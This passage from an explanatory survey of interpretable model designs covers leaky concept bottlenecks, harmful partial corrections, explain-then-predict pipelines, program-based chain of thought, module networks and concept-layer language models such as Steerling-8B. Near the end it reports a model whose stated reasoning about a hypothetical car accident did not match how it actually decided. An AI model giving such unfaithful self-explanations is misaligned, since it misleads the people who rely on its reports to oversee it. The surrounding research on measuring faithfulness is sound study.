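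An experiment with an ordinary network supports this idea. Espinosa Zarlenga computed the additional loss with 22 of the network's units set to the true concept values, but never trained those units to predict the concepts. The units still learned to predict their assigned concepts, with an average score of 81, where guessing scores 50. The network also became more accurate when given the true values.

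The benefit depends on corrections leaving the leaked information in place. In the crow example, replacing 0.9 with the true value 1 erases the only clue to the species. The same thing happened in a test on AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts. Jointly trained networks without a side channel started out more accurate than the strict bottleneck if they had trained with L_int, but became less accurate as corrections accumulated.

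### Corrections that make predictions worse

L_int covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. A real user would probably check a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, asked what happens then, and Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

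η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before

and prove that it can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and the sufficiency of the residual almost holds.

Their construction is easier to follow as a story about house prices. Suppose a garage adds 1 to a house's price and a sea view adds 10. Half of all houses have a garage and, independently, half have a view. "Garage" is a named concept, and the view is not on the list. The side channel carries a 1 if the network's prediction about the garage differs from the truth about the view, and a 0 if they match. The predictor works out the view by comparing the side channel with the garage value. Now take a house with both features whose garage the network has missed:

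| | Garage value | Side channel | View inferred | Predicted addition | True addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | Yes | 10 | 11 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 11 |

The user's correction is right, but it makes the prediction far worse because the predictor was using the wrong garage value to decode the side channel. If the network misjudges 1% of garages, correcting them all raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. In this case, the residual lacks only 0.08 of the 1 bit of information about the view, so the first condition nearly holds.

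The harm can be arbitrarily large only because the proof allows the view's value to increase as mistakes become rarer. If the view always adds 10, the harm shrinks to zero as the network gets better at spotting garages. A network that fully minimised L_int would also avoid this failure, since it could pass on the view directly and make no errors after a correction. The theorem is therefore an argument against treating the two conditions as a guarantee, while the case against the loss has to come from experiments. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for useful corrections, since much depends on how the predictor uses its inputs.

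In the main experiment, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 CUB attributes, which left out varying amounts of information about the species. For each list, they trained three hybrids and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, 91.2% of the sequences passed through a harmful state.

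Their remedy is a second loss that penalises every step in the wrong direction:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

If the loss along a sequence goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and then to 0.45, the first step adds 0.03 to the penalty and the second adds nothing. L_int would include only the final 0.45. With both losses, the share of sequences with a harmful state fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

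These percentages make the problem look worse than it was, because a state counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001. With L_int alone, the highest rise along the way averaged 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 0.800 to 0.796. Adding L_mono reduced it to 0.0004. But these losses are averaged over all the test photographs, so small gains on most of them could hide large harm to a few.

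Harm was greater when the concept list left out more information about the species. The pattern was similar in synthetic data, where correcting all the concepts did more harm as the unlisted factors became more important. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage for incomplete lists, so corrections need the most checking in the networks where leakage is most needed.

### Useful networks and faithful explanations

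Espinosa Zarlenga's results are strong evidence that a leaky network can be useful, because it can be much more accurate than a strict one and still respond to corrections. Verghese and colleagues qualify the second point. A user who corrects only a few concepts cannot assume that each correction helps, though the average harm was tiny with both losses.

Faithfulness is harder to settle. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in each network's predictor. On average, the hybrid and the strict network shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two strict networks trained with different seeds (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that the hybrid uses concepts much as the strict network does.

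That may be true of the named concepts, but the comparison is weak evidence about the other 500 units. Many small weights can add up to a large effect, and the values they multiply can be any size. The accuracy figures suggest that the effect was large, since the hybrid identified about 26 more birds in every hundred than the strict network, and the named concepts cannot account for that gain. A user who saw only the 22 concepts would often not see what decided the prediction.

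Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts cannot fully explain even a strict network's predictions. This confuses the prediction with the correct label. Twenty-two concepts are too few to determine a bird's species, but the strict network's prediction depends only on their values, so the explanation is complete for g even when the prediction is wrong.

The absence of harmful corrections does not show that an explanation is faithful either. If a predictor ignored its named concepts and relied entirely on the side channel, no correction would change its output, so the harm would be zero for every set of concepts and L_mono would also be zero. A more direct test would keep the concept values fixed, replace the residual with one from another photograph, and count how often the prediction changes.

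If the predictor adds up weighted values, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, the display could also show the total contribution of the unnamed units on a separate line. Users still would not know what those units represent, but they would see when the units had outweighed the named concepts.

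## Language models built around an explicit explanation

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which don't have to come from the input or a fixed list of concepts. Most chatbots have no structure that ties the answer to the explanation, but some language models are built with one. In an explain-then-predict pipeline, one model writes an explanation and a second model answers from the explanation alone. Some other systems translate the question into a program and run it, and others compute scores for named concepts just before they choose each word.

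### Answering from a written explanation

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, built pipelines from two copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The extractor e receives a question and three possible answers. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The extractor learns to write explanations like the one a person wrote for this example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The predictor g receives the explanation and the three answers, but not the question. As in FRESH, the two parts are trained separately.

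For comparison, the table includes a joint model, which read the question and wrote an answer followed by an explanation, and a model that gave only an answer. In the sentence-pair task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| Common-sense questions, three choices | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
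| Common-sense questions, five choices | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The pipeline did much worse on the common-sense questions, partly because the explanations were written to accompany the question and were not sufficient on their own. Even with human explanations, the predictor reached only 68.63% accuracy on the five-choice questions, while a model that also saw the question reached 80.84%.

The pipeline's explanations were also less useful than the joint model's. When the same predictor received the joint model's explanations instead, its accuracy on the common-sense questions rose by about eight percentage points. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn the answers in order to write good explanations. But the joint model writes its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can repeat the answer. For the hamburger question, it wrote that "having fun is the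 only thing that people are trying to do". A predictor can get the answer from this sentence even though it doesn't explain why the answer is right.

They also tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations depend on the same things. When they added noise to the input, both began to fail at roughly the same noise level. Removing the words that mattered most to the answer also damaged the explanation, and vice versa. They describe passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness, but not proof of it. The noise test is particularly weak, because at the level where both outputs failed, the model was writing phrases like "a hamburger is a hamburger" and had apparently lost the ability to write sensible text of any kind.

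### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation that restates the answer is the written counterpart of a coded rationale. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, developed a score that gives no credit for this. Take a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, with the explanation "People can ride horses. The answer is True." The method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to reason, so it relies on giveaway words such as "True", and an attribution method identifies them.
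2. A language model rewrites the giveaway words to suit each possible answer. One copy of the explanation now ends with "True" and another with "False", but the correct answer attached to both is still "yes".
3. An evaluation model trains on all the copies, with a penalty if its best predictions would differ between the sets of copies. It therefore learns to ignore the rewritten words.

The score is the average of

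log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

where x is the question, r the explanation and y the correct answer. The first probability comes from the evaluation model and the second from a model that sees only the question. A higher score means that the explanation adds more support for the correct answer.

The table gives scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The last column shows the gain in accuracy when a model sees the explanation as well as the question, a measure from Wiegreffe and colleagues.

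| Explanation | RORA | RORA without steps 1–3 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.406 |
| Question and answer merged into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.406 |

Without the three steps, an explanation that only states the answer scores 0.673, close to the maximum of about 0.69 for two equally likely answers. RORA scores it near zero, and adding the answer to the human-written facts barely changes their RORA score. RORA ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, from GPT-4 at the top to Flan-T5 at the bottom. The gain in accuracy produced the same order, so this result is not evidence that RORA is the better measure.

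RORA measures how well an explanation supports the correct answer, not whether the model used the explanation. In a pipeline, the predictor has to use the explanation, so RORA can help show whether the explanation gives the predictor reasons or the answer itself. It cannot detect an extractor that selects an answer internally and then writes true facts that favour it, which is also the problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's "disappointed" example.

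### Translating the question into a program

If the explanation is a program, a computer can run it exactly as written. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as the extractor and a solver as the predictor. The solver is ordinary software that follows fixed rules, such as the Python interpreter.

In one example, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. The language model writes

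minutes_rob = 2 * 60

minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40

and the interpreter returns 280. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model reasons in sentences before it answers, the output mixed up hours and minutes and gave 120.

The table compares the two methods on five of the ten datasets, using OpenAI's Codex as the language model.

| Task | Reasoning in sentences | Program and solver |
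|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Plans for a household robot | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the benefit in mathematics came from the solver. When the language model had to work out the program's result itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points. The main exception was StrategyQA, whose questions depend more on recalling facts than on calculation. Codex also often made syntax errors in the logic language used for these questions.

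The guarantee covers only the solver's part. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation is "still opaque". To decide whether an apple would sink in water, for example, the program compares the apple's density, 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre, with water's density of 1. The solver makes the comparison, but the language model supplied both numbers, and the user cannot tell how it chose them. In principle the language model could work out the whole answer itself and write a program that only prints it, like the SENN whose only concept is the prediction itself.

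The programs also contain English comments, which make them easier for non-programmers to follow. The solver ignores these comments, and nothing in the main experiments ensured that they matched the code, so a user who reads only the comments cannot be sure that they describe the calculation. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four tasks tested.

A program can be run faithfully and still contain false claims. Among correctly answered StrategyQA questions, human raters considered only 66.7% of the explanations fully correct. One program produced the correct answer that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but it relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. The explanation is still useful because it shows that the right answer depended on a false claim.

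*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and claims that its reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the translation is wrong, the solver's steps still explain the answer, but they solve a different problem from the one the user posed. Recent systems still have this difficulty. *SymbolLKG* (2026) returns error messages to the language model, which revises its code until the code executes or time runs out. This can repair invalid code, but a valid program for the wrong problem produces no error message. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges translation errors and loosens the logical rules to cope with them.

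These systems add a solver to an existing language model, so they can benefit when the language model improves. Lyu and colleagues exceeded 95% accuracy on six of their ten datasets when they replaced Codex with GPT-4.

### Modules that do each other's work

Neural module networks also turn a sentence into a program, but small neural networks carry out the steps. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

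equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The "find" module should mark every dog in the picture, and "filter" should keep the black ones. The sentence is true if the two counts match.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether each module performed the task it was named for. In one picture with a dog that was not black, the network correctly answered "false", but the "find" module had missed one of the dogs and seemed to be doing some of the filtering as well. Training had rewarded only the final answer, so the modules could divide the work in any way that produced it.

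The researchers supplied correct programs for pairs of photographs, then compared each module's output with objects that people had marked. They measured the match with the F1 score, which could reach at most 0.89 given the boxes available to the network.

| Network | Accuracy | Match with human markings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
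| Modules, counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with all the remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter had access to visual features of the objects, so it could do work meant for the "find" and "filter" modules. The best version used a counter without this access and trained those two modules on other photographs with labelled objects. It also hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Otherwise, "find[llamas]" could pick up the word "eating" from elsewhere in the sentence and mark no llamas because none in the picture was eating.

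These remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and still left a large gap. Some of the gap reflects poor object recognition rather than modules performing the wrong function. The best network scored 0.71 for finding dogs but only 0.05 for finding safety pins.

In a similar network for questions about text, training some modules on their intended outputs improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Another version included a module that could skip the program's steps and extract an answer directly, much like the side channel in a concept bottleneck. This module raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful.

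### Concept layers in text classifiers and generators

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds concept layers to existing language models. For classification, ChatGPT lists concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A separate model scores how close each concept is to each training text, and the concept layer learns to predict these scores.

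The resulting classifiers matched ordinary ones to within about 0.6 percentage points on four datasets, but only after a correction to the training scores. The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept and the text belong to different classes. If a favourable review complains about high prices, its score for "overpriced" becomes zero. The unit can therefore learn to detect "overpriced, in an unfavourable review", so the concept includes information about the review's class. On restaurant reviews, accuracy was 93.1% without the correction and 98.1% with it, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary classifier.

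Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama3-8B a layer of unnamed units beside the concept units. The final layer uses both to score every possible next word. To keep the unnamed units from also encoding the concepts, they trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from those units, and trained the units to make the classifier fail.

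They tested this by turning one concept up and the others down, then checking whether the generated text matched that concept. They also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

| Training data | Text matched concept | Without the opposing classifier | Perplexity | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
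| Restaurant and business reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar because text that lacks fluency can reach about 500. However, perplexity roughly doubled for restaurant and business reviews.

The experiment shows that the concepts can influence the text, but it does not measure what share of an ordinary prediction comes from them. The news model had only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology). These cannot determine the next word of an article, so most of the information behind each prediction must come from the unnamed units. The tests also changed only one attribute at a time. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) extends the design to several attributes at once and reports that the method for setting concept values can fail for combinations absent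 from training.

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model with concepts from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company describes how an automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with over 33,000 concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model also has about 100,000 concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual for whatever remains. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

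score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Suppose these three parts contribute 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5 to the score for "sparrow". Concepts then account for 87.5% of the score, but named concepts account for only 37.5%. The share for all concepts can therefore be much higher than the share for named concepts. Guide Labs reports that in larger training runs, more of the prediction went through concepts and less through the residual.

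The model has a residual, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the design when it describes it as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", even if the residual is small. The Guide Labs software page calls one of the model's outputs a "small correction term".

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic argued that the concepts might make the model look interpretable without affecting its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this objection, because removing a concept's contribution changes the score by that amount. But the concept layer comes after all the transformer layers, which do most of the computation. The sum therefore shows how the concepts affect the next token, but not how the model arrived at them or whether their labels are right. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of a text-understanding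 model, which could expose more of the computation, but the model learns these concepts itself.

In February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the release of the base model, which had not had the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. Steerling-8B trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens and scored within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used about 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concepts, since the models also differ in data and design. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

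### Leading models and their free explanations

No leading language model is known to use any of these designs as its basic structure. Chatbots that write and run code come closest to Faithful Chain-of-Thought. But they usually read the program's result and then write the answer themselves, so the answer need not follow from the program. They normally explain their decisions in free text.

Such explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

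(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger.

This is evidence against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. But in 5–15% of cases, every predicting model was wrong when given the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of four women in a hypothetical car accident, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it intervened despite the equal numbers, so the men again died instead of the women.

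Training can make free-form explanations more faithful without changing the model's structure. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words or phrases into questions and rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 and stayed high on new datasets. The improvement transferred poorly to other kinds of insertion. After training on random words, only one of the two models improved somewhat at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion.
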